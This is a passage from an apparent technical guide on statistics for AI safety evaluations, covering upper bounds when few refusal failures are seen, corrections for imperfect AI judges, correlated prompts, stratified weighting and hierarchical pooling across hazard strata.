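At a failure rate of 20 percent, using PPI++ to combine 200 expert labels with the machine judge's labels gives an estimate as good as one from about 940 expert labels alone. At 1 percent, the same 200 are only as good as about 275, and the other two corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. At that rate, the judge makes about two mistakes for every real failure, so correcting for them adds more noise than the extra machine-labeled answers remove.

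Even PPI++ can give badly wrong estimates when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, a random sample of 200 answers has a 13 percent chance of containing no failures. PPI++ then sets λ to zero and estimates a failure rate of zero, however many answers the judge has flagged elsewhere. The usual standard error would also be zero, making the estimate look certain.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can use labelled answers whose failure rate differs from that of the test answers. For instance, an evaluator could deliberately collect extra failures to measure the judge's sensitivity. Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that represent the ones under test. Rogan–Gladen loses its advantage if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes between the two sets, which is a real danger when the labelled answers come from another field or model.

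Splitting the expert labels by verdict is more efficient than drawing them at random. With 100 labels on flagged answers and 100 on unflagged ones, the standard error in the illustration falls to about 0.3 points. However, only ten of the 9,712 unflagged answers are failures, so the experts have a 90 percent chance of finding none of them. If they find none, up to 3 percent of the unflagged answers could still be failures.

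Sorting the answers by kind makes this search much easier. Suppose people without specialist training can confirm that 9,000 of the unflagged answers are plain refusals. The ten missed failures are then among the other 712, and experts who label 100 of those have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. If they find none, the upper bound on the missed failures is about 21 answers, compared with about 290 without sorting.

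Skipping the expert check for the 9,000 answers classed as refusals works only if they really are refusals. SciHazard's automated refusal check was right on 498 of 500 answers, but in both of its mistakes the model had put real technical content inside a long safety warning. Only short answers that contain nothing but a refusal should skip the expert check.

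## Confidence bounds when few or no failures are seen

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can miss failures by chance, so an evaluator who finds no failures should also report an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with that result.

### When every answer is safe

If a model fails on a share p of requests, a random request has a 1 − p chance of getting a safe answer. The chance that n independent requests all get safe answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

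(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article.

| Prompts, with no failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
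| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The shortcut gives a bound that is much too high for five prompts, but *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) treats it as accurate to within about one percentage point when n is above 30.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell a hypothetical case from the 1983 article. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. So 167 patients are too few to show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the same warning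 about operations with no reported complications. Similarly, 40 safe answers from a new model can't show that it is safer than an old model with a failure rate of 2 percent.

The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a bound above the true failure rate across many tests. It doesn't mean that this model's failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

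Halving the bound requires about twice as many safe answers. A bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, but the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100 items.

These bounds also assume that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share s, the evaluator should divide the bound by s. The judge that Timm and colleagues tested missed 33 percent of failures in biology. At that miss rate, 500 biology answers with no failures flagged would give a bound of about 0.9 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

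### When there are a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to results with some failures. If the model fails k times in n answers, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5 percent. For two failures in 40 answers, the upper bound is 14.9 percent. At that rate, the chance of no failures is 0.2 percent, of one failure 1.1 percent, and of two failures 3.7 percent, which add up to 5 percent.

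The Wilson method uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, as an approximation. It accepts any true rate p that exceeds the observed rate by no more than 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The square root is the standard error of the observed rate if p is the true rate, and only 5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, the distribution after k failures in n answers is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The upper bound is the rate with 95 percent of this distribution below it. This equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more safe answer, so the two bounds are usually close.

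| Method | 0 failures in 40 | 2 failures in 40 | 2 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.2% | 14.9% | 1.25% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.25% |
| Wilson | 6.3% | 14.0% | 1.20% |
| Usual normal approximation | 0% | 10.7% | 0.86% |

Published intervals are often two-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is a one-sided 97.5 percent bound. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases for Claude. The exact two-sided 95 percent interval is 0.69 to 9.43 percent, while the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 8.4 percent.

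### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars in AI evaluations rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The evaluator calculates the standard error as √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate in n answers, and adds 1.645 times that amount to r to get an upper bound. If there are no failures, r and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is zero even with only four answers, which are too few to show that the model never fails.

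With a few failures, the interval has some width but is still too narrow. The bottom row of the table gives an upper bound of 10.7 percent for two failures in 40. If that were the true rate, a test of that size would find two or fewer failures nearly one time in five, rather than the intended one in 20. The same is true of the bound for two failures in 500, so a larger test doesn't help if it also finds only a couple of failures.

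Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to check how often various confidence intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, and for each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing results from the sample, also fell short. Like the normal approximation, it gives a zero-width interval when a test has no failures, because every redraw has none either. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

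A shortfall of 2.5 points understates the problem for refusal failures, because most of the simulated rates were far from zero. When Anglin simulated ten items with a success rate of 95 percent, equivalent to a failure rate of 5 percent, the normal interval contained the true rate only 40 percent of the time. About 60 percent of such tests have no failures, and in those tests the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. At a failure rate of 1 percent, this would happen in 37 percent of tests with 100 prompts.

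### Which bound to use

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary, but unlike the others, these intervals guarantee that the upper bound is too low in at most 5 percent of tests, whatever the true failure rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) relies on this guarantee to limit the error rate of AI judges that can decline to give a verdict, and includes a short proof. The bound can fall below the true rate only when a test produces so few failures that the chance of seeing that many or fewer was less than 5 percent. By definition, counts that low occur in at most 5 percent of tests.

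Wilson's method doesn't have this guarantee. With no failures, its one-sided bound is about 2.7/n instead of 3/n. If the true rate is just above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures is nearly 7 percent. In Anglin's simulations, two-sided 95 percent Wilson intervals contained the true rate only 89 percent of the time in the worst case, while Clopper–Pearson intervals always contained it at least 95 percent of the time.

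Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice for deciding whether to release a model, because a bound that is too low could do much more damage than one that is too high. In the examples above, its upper bound is less than one percentage point higher than the alternatives. Wilson or Bayesian intervals are better for describing results across many topics or models, where being right on average matters more than a guarantee for each one.

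With no failures, a Bayesian bound also depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. For 40 safe answers, it gives a bound of 4.7 percent instead of 7.0. Winkler and colleagues argue that no prior is neutral here, so analysts should use what they know. For the new contrast agent, they choose a prior with the old agent's risk as its average and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a bound of 0.11 percent. Without it, the bound would be 1.8 percent, and reaching 0.11 percent would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction.

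An informative prior may be reasonable for a drug that resembles an old one. But an obscure hazard topic usually has no comparable record, so the prior would be mostly guesswork, and a developer could choose one that makes a short test look like a very long one. An evaluator who uses an informative prior should also publish the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper bound on an error rate can make another calculation understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent when the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, and 5.3 percent when the best estimate of that rate was used.

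The same problem arises when an evaluator corrects for a judge's mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity flags 2 percent of a model's answers, and experts find no false alarms among 300 safe answers. If the evaluator assumes a false-alarm rate of zero, the corrected failure rate is 2.2 percent. Using the upper bound of 1 percent for the false-alarm rate halves the corrected failure rate to 1.1 percent, so the model looks safer.

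### Prompts that share a topic

All these bounds assume that the results are independent, but a model that fails on one request about a compound is more likely to fail on the next request about it. The within-topic correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if results on the same topic are no more alike than results on different topics, and 1 if every prompt on a topic gets the same result. With m prompts per topic, the design effect, or how many times larger the variance is than for independent prompts, is

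1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test has 25 topics with 20 prompts each and a within-topic correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. For estimating an average, the 500 prompts give about as much information as 500/4.8 ≈ 104 independent prompts, which is the effective sample size.

Correlations in real evaluations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which gave a design effect of about 40. Correcting for this widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study measured refusal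 failures, so an evaluator would have to measure the correlation for hazard topics.

Ignoring correlation between texts from the same person can make a confidence bound much less reliable than its stated level. Anglin simulated samples of about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a correlation of about 0.11 between texts from the same person. A 95 percent interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65 percent of the time.

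More topics are worth much more than more paraphrases. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 throughout.

| Topics | Prompts per topic | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 8.8 | 114 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 278 |

Doubling the number of prompts per topic adds almost nothing. However many prompts a topic has, together they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, so 25 topics can never be worth more than 125 prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how low this ceiling can be. When models rated the same item ten times, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In Anglin's calculation for 400 texts with a correlation of 0.1, the margin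 of error was 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. (Extra prompts still help an evaluator who wants a precise rate for one particular topic.)

### Bounding a clean test with correlated prompts

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 104 into the zero-failure formula, which would give a bound of 2.8 percent. The exact formula requires a whole number of independent tests, while the effective sample size is an approximation based on variance. A beta-binomial model is better because it gives each topic its own failure rate. These rates follow a beta distribution with average p, and its spread determines the correlation.

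In this model, the first prompt on a topic fails with probability p. After i safe answers, the chance that the next prompt fails is p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + iρ). If p is 2 percent and ρ is 0.2, the chance drops to 0.35 percent by the twentieth prompt, because 19 safe answers suggest that the AI handles this topic well. Each extra safe answer is therefore less surprising and provides less evidence.

In a test with 25 topics and 20 prompts per topic, multiplying the chances of a safe answer across a topic's 20 prompts gives the chance that the topic has no failures. Raising that to the power of 25 gives the chance that the whole test has no failures. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. The table compares the two approaches for this test when no failures are seen.

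| Within-topic correlation | Effective sample size | Bound from the exact formula with that size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 172 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 6.1% | 3.3% |

Using the reduced sample size in the exact formula gives too pessimistic a bound when no failures are seen. The variance depends on how strongly failures cluster, but the probability of seeing no failures depends only on how many topics produce any.

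The beta-binomial bound depends on the correlation, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The evaluator has to take it from an earlier model or another stratum, or assume a high value to be safe. The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. If a few topics fail on 22 percent of prompts and the rest never fail, the correlation can still be 0.2, but the bound rises from 1.6 to about 2.5 percent. An evaluator can avoid both assumptions by counting topics instead of prompts. If all 25 topics have no failures, the bound on the share of topics that would show a failure in 20 prompts is 11.3 percent.

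Simulation results for the simpler method are mixed. Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. Anglin got good coverage by putting the effective sample size into Wilson's formula, with a further adjustment for having few clusters. But Anglin's simulations used an error rate of 10 percent, so they provide little evidence about tests with no failures.

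### Bounds for many strata at once

Suppose an evaluator runs 40 prompts in each of 20 strata, all independent, and sees no failures. Taken alone, each stratum has a 95 percent upper bound of 7.2 percent on its failure rate. But each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error among the bounds. Each of the 20 gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the evaluator solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.0025 and gets a bound of 13.9 percent. All 20 bounds then hold together with at least 95 percent confidence, because the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. This is true even if the strata's results are correlated.

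The correction is for an evaluator who will publish 20 separate bounds whatever the results. If a decision depends on one stratum that the evaluator named in advance, 7.2 percent is the right bound without correction. The correction is also unnecessary if the evaluator commits in advance to a single claim, that every stratum's failure rate is below 7.2 percent, and makes it only if all 800 answers are safe. If any stratum had a higher rate, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of showing no failures.

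Comparisons between models or settings need similar care. In *PresenceBench*, one version of a system had six safety failures in 72 cases and another had one in 72. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur about 12 percent of the time (p = 0.116). A Holm correction for the other safety comparisons raised the p-value to 0.579. *PresenceBench* therefore treats the gap as a lead to investigate.

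The evaluator should again use the pooled results to bound the overall rate. If the strata are equally large, the 800 safe answers give a bound of about 0.4 percent.

### The stratum that looks worst

When failures do appear, the highest observed rate is probably above that stratum's true rate, because the highest result tends to come from a stratum where chance raised the count. If the true failure rate is 5 percent in all 20 strata and each gets 40 prompts, the highest observed rate will average about 12 percent. The stratum with the highest observed rate also may not be the weakest. If one stratum has a true rate of 10 percent and the other 19 have 5 percent, the weak stratum has only about a one in four chance of showing more failures than every other stratum.

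A fresh sample corrects the overestimate because the bad luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second. For example, the top stratum might have five failures in 40 prompts, or 12.5 percent, and then 11 failures in 200 new ones. The evaluator should report the new rate of 5.5 percent, with an upper bound of 8.9 percent. Pooling the two samples would give 6.7 percent, which would still be inflated by the first sample's bad luck.

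The new prompts should come from the same frame and cover newly drawn topics, since paraphrases of the original failures would preserve any bad luck in the first draw of topics. Retesting several of the strata with the highest observed failure rates is also sensible, because the stratum with the highest true rate may have ranked second or third in the first test. If the evaluator then reports the worst of the retested strata, its bound needs a Bonferroni correction for the number retested.

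An evaluator who can't afford a retest can still use the original Bonferroni bound, which is valid for the worst stratum because it covers all 20 at once. But for five failures in 40 prompts, that bound is 33 percent.

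## Combining strata with weights and statistical models

Some decisions need a single failure rate for all hazardous requests as well as a bound for each stratum. An evaluator who oversampled obscure topics has to correct for that with weights. But weights can't make up for having only 20 tests in a stratum, so statisticians have also developed models that estimate its failure rate using data from similar strata as well.

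### The weighted estimate

The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is the traffic-weighted average from earlier, r = Σ Wₕrₕ, where Wₕ is a stratum's share of hazardous requests and rₕ is its observed failure rate. The estimated variance of r is Σ Wₕ²rₕ(1 − rₕ)/nₕ, where nₕ is the number of prompts in the stratum. Suppose the evaluator with four strata and 2,000 prompts used 500 prompts in each stratum, and the results matched the rates assumed earlier.

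| Stratum | Share of hazardous requests | Failures in 500 | Failure rate | Adds to overall rate | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known dangers | 90% | 5 | 1% | 0.90 points | 96.3% |
| Specialist topics | 7% | 25 | 5% | 0.35 points | 2.8% |
| Obscure chemistry | 2% | 100 | 20% | 0.40 points | 0.8% |
| Obscure physics | 1% | 50 | 10% | 0.10 points | 0.1% |

The weighted failure rate is 1.75 percent, with a standard error of 0.41 points.

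This is a special case of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It works for any sample with known inclusion probabilities:

r = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of requests in the frame, πᵢ is the inclusion probability of request i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. The sum covers only the sampled requests. If the frame has 100,000 requests, the evaluator has tested one in 180 requests on well-known dangers, one in 14 on specialist topics, one in four on obscure chemistry and one in two on obscure physics. The observed failures therefore represent 5 × 180 + 25 × 14 + 100 × 4 + 50 × 2 = 1,750 failures in the frame, or 1.75 percent of requests.

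The estimate is unbiased because each failing request adds 1 to the sum on average. For example, a failing request with a 1 in 180 chance of selection adds 180 if it is sampled and 0 otherwise.

The method fails if the real selection probabilities differ from those in the formula. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this with AI responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true average much less than 95 percent of the time.

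### What 9 percent and 1.75 percent mean

The raw failure rate in this test is 180 in 2,000, or 9 percent. That would be the overall rate if people asked about the four strata equally often. The raw rate depends on how the evaluator divided the prompts among the strata. Dividing them in proportion to how often people ask about each stratum would have given a raw rate of about 1.75 percent for the same model. A developer who publishes only raw rates could therefore make a model look five times safer by changing the mix of prompts.

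The weighted rate estimates how often the model fails on the hazardous requests that users send. Readers who see only this rate will miss the 20 percent failure rate on obscure chemistry, so the evaluator should also publish each stratum's failure rate and weight. The evaluator should also explain that the raw rate describes only the test set.

Raw averages can mislead in capability tests too. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) give an example from the UK AI Security Institute in *HiBayES*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, so its raw average was about 78 percent. Their statistical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, at about 65 percent. They consider the raw average an overestimate, but the midpoint is better only for someone who cares equally about coding and reasoning.

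### The price of unequal weights

Unequal weights usually make an average less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula that estimates the design effect from the weights wᵢ alone:

n Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

In the illustration it gives 3.3, which suggests that the 2,000 prompts give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 610. The actual ratio of the variances is 1.9, so the equivalent simple random sample is about 1,030 prompts.

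Kish's formula overstates the loss of precision here because it assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, but the largest weights belong to the well-known dangers, where nearly every answer is safe and results vary least. If the model instead failed on 20 percent of requests about well-known dangers and 1 percent of the others, the actual ratio would be 3.5, slightly worse than the formula gives. It is better to calculate the variance from the stratum results and use Kish's formula as a quick warning.

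*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. Each day the company draws a random sample that favors items with many views and high risk scores, then weights the results to correct for that bias. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

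Their simulations show that too much oversampling can make estimates less precise. In an artificial population with a violation rate of 0.5 percent, selecting items by views multiplied by risk score, instead of by views alone, narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Squaring the risk score narrowed it by roughly another 15 percent. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the weights were so unequal that the effective sample size, by Kish's formula, was only about 1 percent of the actual size.

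A single wrong label can also greatly distort the overall rate if it has a large weight. In the four-stratum illustration, each failure on a well-known danger adds 0.18 points to the overall rate, about a tenth of the total, while each failure on obscure physics adds 0.002 points. When Pinterest's figures rise unexpectedly, experts check the most influential violations before the company accepts the change as real. A safety evaluator could do the same, but should also have experts check some of the answers labeled safe in the heavily weighted stratum, because checking failures alone can only lower the rate.

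Some analysts trim the weights by capping the largest ones, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. If the evaluator cut the weight for well-known dangers from 180 to 90, the standard error would barely fall, from 0.41 to 0.39 percentage points, and the estimate would rise from 1.75 to 2.4 percent. Trimming makes no sense here because the large weight reflects how common requests about well-known dangers are.

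Trimming can help when a few sampled items each represent a huge number of others. In the earlier two-phase illustration, each sampled conversation that the classifier hadn't flagged represented about 2,000 others. The true total was 1,000 cases, and the estimate had a standard error of about 640. Capping that weight at 200 would reduce the typical error, including bias, to about 210. But the estimate would then average only 820, because it would count only a tenth of the cases the classifier missed. An evaluator who needs to avoid understating a hazard should instead prevent extreme weights when designing the sample, by setting a minimum selection probability.

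### When the shares are uncertain

The evaluator usually has to estimate the shares from a sample of traffic. If that sample contains M random hazardous requests, estimating the shares adds about Σ Wₕ(rₕ − r)²/M to the variance of the overall rate. With M = 2,000, the standard error in the illustration rises only from 0.408 to 0.413 points.

A change in what people ask can matter much more. Suppose attackers increase the share of hazardous requests in each obscure stratum tenfold, to 20 percent for chemistry and 10 percent for physics, and the other two strata shrink in proportion. The table shows the overall rate and its standard error under the three ways of dividing the budget.

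| Shares | Overall rate | Standard error, equal allocation | Neyman | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.75% | 0.41 points | 0.26 points | 0.29 points |
| Obscure strata ten times as common | 5.9% | 0.48 points | 0.82 points | 1.4 points |

The overall rate more than triples. The increase is about ten times the original standard error under equal allocation, so an interval that treats the shares as fixed can overstate the precision of the estimate. Equal allocation gives a fairly precise estimate under both sets of shares, while the other two allocations are much less precise if obscure requests become common.

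The evaluator can also calculate how far the shares would have to move to change a decision. Each percentage point of requests that moves from well-known dangers to obscure chemistry adds 0.19 points to the overall rate. If the developer's limit were 3 percent, the model would exceed it once obscure chemistry rose from 2 to about 8.6 percent of requests.

### Intervals when a stratum has no failures

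Suppose the 500 prompts on well-known dangers had produced no failures, with the other results unchanged. The weighted rate would be 0.85 percent. The upper bound for the overall rate would be only 0.98 percent, because the variance formula would treat the failure rate on well-known dangers as exactly zero. But if that rate were actually 0.4 percent, the 500 prompts would still produce no failures 13 percent of the time, and the overall rate would be about 1.2 percent.

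| Method | 95 percent upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation for every stratum | 0.98% |
| Bayesian simulation, all rates equally plausible | 1.4% |
| Exact bound for the stratum with no failures, normal approximation for the rest | 1.7% |
| Exact bound for every stratum, with a Bonferroni correction | 1.9% |

For the Bayesian bound, the evaluator draws a plausible failure rate for each stratum from that stratum's beta distribution, multiplies each rate by the stratum's weight, and adds the results. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the bound is the value that 95 percent of the totals fall below. The third method divides the 5 percent allowed error equally between the stratum with no failures and the other three combined. The last method divides it among all four strata. Its bound is high because it allows for all four strata being at their upper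 bounds at once.

The third method seems a good choice for a release decision. It uses the normal approximation only for strata with at least 25 failures, where the approximation works reasonably well. The Bayesian bound again depends on the prior.

A stratum with no observed failures affects the overall rate much less if its share of the total is small. If obscure physics made up 1 percent of the total and had no failures in 500 prompts, its upper bound of 0.6 percent would add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate.

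### Borrowing from similar strata

If a stratum has four failures in 20 prompts, the observed failure rate is 20 percent, but the exact 95 percent lower and upper bounds are 7 and 40 percent. National surveys have the same difficulty with small districts. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that a district may have very few respondents or none, which makes estimates from its own data highly variable or unusable. Small-area estimation addresses this with a model that combines each district's data with information from other districts.

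The standard model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced in 1979, takes a weighted average for each area:

estimate = γ × (area's own result) + (1 − γ) × (model's prediction), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the area's own result, and σ² measures how much the true rates differ from the predictions. When an area has little data, d is large and the estimate stays close to the prediction. As data accumulate, d shrinks and the estimate moves toward the area's own result.

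This formula can go wrong when failures are rare. A stratum with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so γ is 1 and the estimate stays at zero, even after only five prompts. Kawano and colleagues warn that the model's normal approximation is weakest in the smallest groups.

A beta-binomial model avoids the problem by treating the prior information as extra prompts. Suppose similar strata have a failure rate of about 2 percent, and the evaluator weights this information as 50 prompts, which adds one failure in 50 to the data. If the stratum itself has four failures in 20 prompts, the total is 5/70, so the estimate is 7 percent instead of 20. With 100 failures in 500 prompts, the same prior gives 101/550, or 18 percent.

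In a hierarchical model, the evaluator estimates the prior's 2 percent rate and its weight of 50 from all the strata together. The prior gets a large weight if the observed rates differ by little more than chance would produce, and a small weight if they differ widely. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between treating each stratum separately and giving them all the same rate.

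### The dispute over pooling

Pooling reduces error on average. If the strata's true failure rates follow the prior above, the typical error of an estimate from 20 prompts falls from 3.1 to 1.7 points. It also reduces the tendency of the highest observed rate to be too high.

Medical researchers have used pooling for similar reasons when estimating how well a treatment works in small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than standard estimates. For AI evaluation, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that combining direct results with a regression model's predictions gave consistently more precise estimates than either alone. The combined estimates matched the direct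 results when groups were large.

The objection to pooling is that it works worst for exceptional strata, which are the ones a safety test is meant to find. For a stratum with a true failure rate of 20 percent, the typical error from 20 prompts is 8.9 percentage points without pooling and 13.1 with it, and the pooled estimate is nearly always too low. The prior implies that only about one stratum in 56,000 has a failure rate of 20 percent or more. After four failures in 20 prompts, the pooled 95 percent upper bound is 12.8 percent, which is below the observed rate of 20 percent.

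Exceptions like this occur among individual prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts and estimated each prompt's refusal rate separately. The model appeared to refuse most prompts more than 95 percent of the time, but there was a 90 percent probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2 percent of the time. With only a few answers per prompt, strong pooling could have hidden that prompt.

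Health researchers have had the same dispute over hospital death rates. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* found, like many earlier studies, that pooled models identified fewer hospitals as unusually good or bad than unpooled models did. That doesn't show which approach was right, since some of the additional hospitals identified by the unpooled models could have been false alarms. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* describes a common compromise, in which researchers use an unpooled model to test whether a hospital is an outlier and a pooled one to estimate its death rate.

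The same compromise suits safety tests. A false alarm means running perhaps 200 more prompts, while a missed outlier could leave dangerous help available. So the evaluator should use the unpooled results to decide which strata need more testing, and use the pooled rates only to describe the strata as a group.

### Keeping outliers visible

One remedy is a prior with a heavier tail, which allows for a few very unusual strata. The table compares the earlier prior with a mixed one that gives each stratum a 90 percent chance of following the earlier prior and a 10 percent chance of having a failure rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 percent.

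| Failures in 20 prompts | No pooling | Prior worth 50 prompts | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The mixed prior hardly changes the estimates for ordinary strata, but it keeps the outlier visible. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) tests another heavy-tailed prior, the horseshoe, which pulls small differences strongly towards the average and leaves large ones mostly alone. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) addresses the same weakness in standard small-area models, which use a single variance to control how strongly they pool every area.

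Better predictions also help, because the estimate for an obscure stratum then doesn't have to rely on results for well-known dangers. For example, an older model's results might suggest a failure rate of 15 percent for obscure chemistry. If that prior is given the weight of 50 prompts and the current model fails on four of 20, the combined estimate is (7.5 + 4)/70, or about 16 percent.

Kawano and colleagues found that such predictors helped more than pooling itself. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions per type. The typical error was 8.2 points without pooling, and pulling every type's estimate towards a common average barely reduced it. Using earlier models' success rates on the same questions, and grouping related task types, lowered the error to 5.9 points. In a second test, on the user ratings, their chosen model cut the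 average interval width from 15 to 7 points on a 100-point scale in the groups with the least precise direct estimates.

An older model's results could still mislead if that model lacked the knowledge to help with a hazard. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend checking which predictors work on held-out parts of the sample. Evaluators can't do this for a stratum with no tests, although the statistical model can still produce an estimate for it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) cautions that hierarchical priors can't replace missing evidence, so an evaluator should label that estimate as a prediction.

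An evaluator should always report the unpooled result beside the pooled one. *Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* (2026) keeps each district's weighted direct estimate as a benchmark for its models. For the stratum with four failures in 20 prompts, the evaluator would report the pooled estimate of 7 percent, the observed rate of 20 percent and the exact upper bound of 40 percent. The evaluator can also check whether the result is surprising under the prior. A stratum that followed the prior worth 50 prompts would have a 0.6 percent chance of four or more failures in 20, which is a good reason to test this stratum further.

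### Gains in AI evaluation

Hierarchical models are spreading in AI evaluation, mostly for capability tests. Luettgau and colleagues designed theirs for tests with fewer than about 20 results per group, which are common when one task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical modeling with three simpler methods. The hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects an agent's performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters. This stability is useful but doesn't prove accuracy, because a strong prior can also hold an estimate steady at the wrong value.

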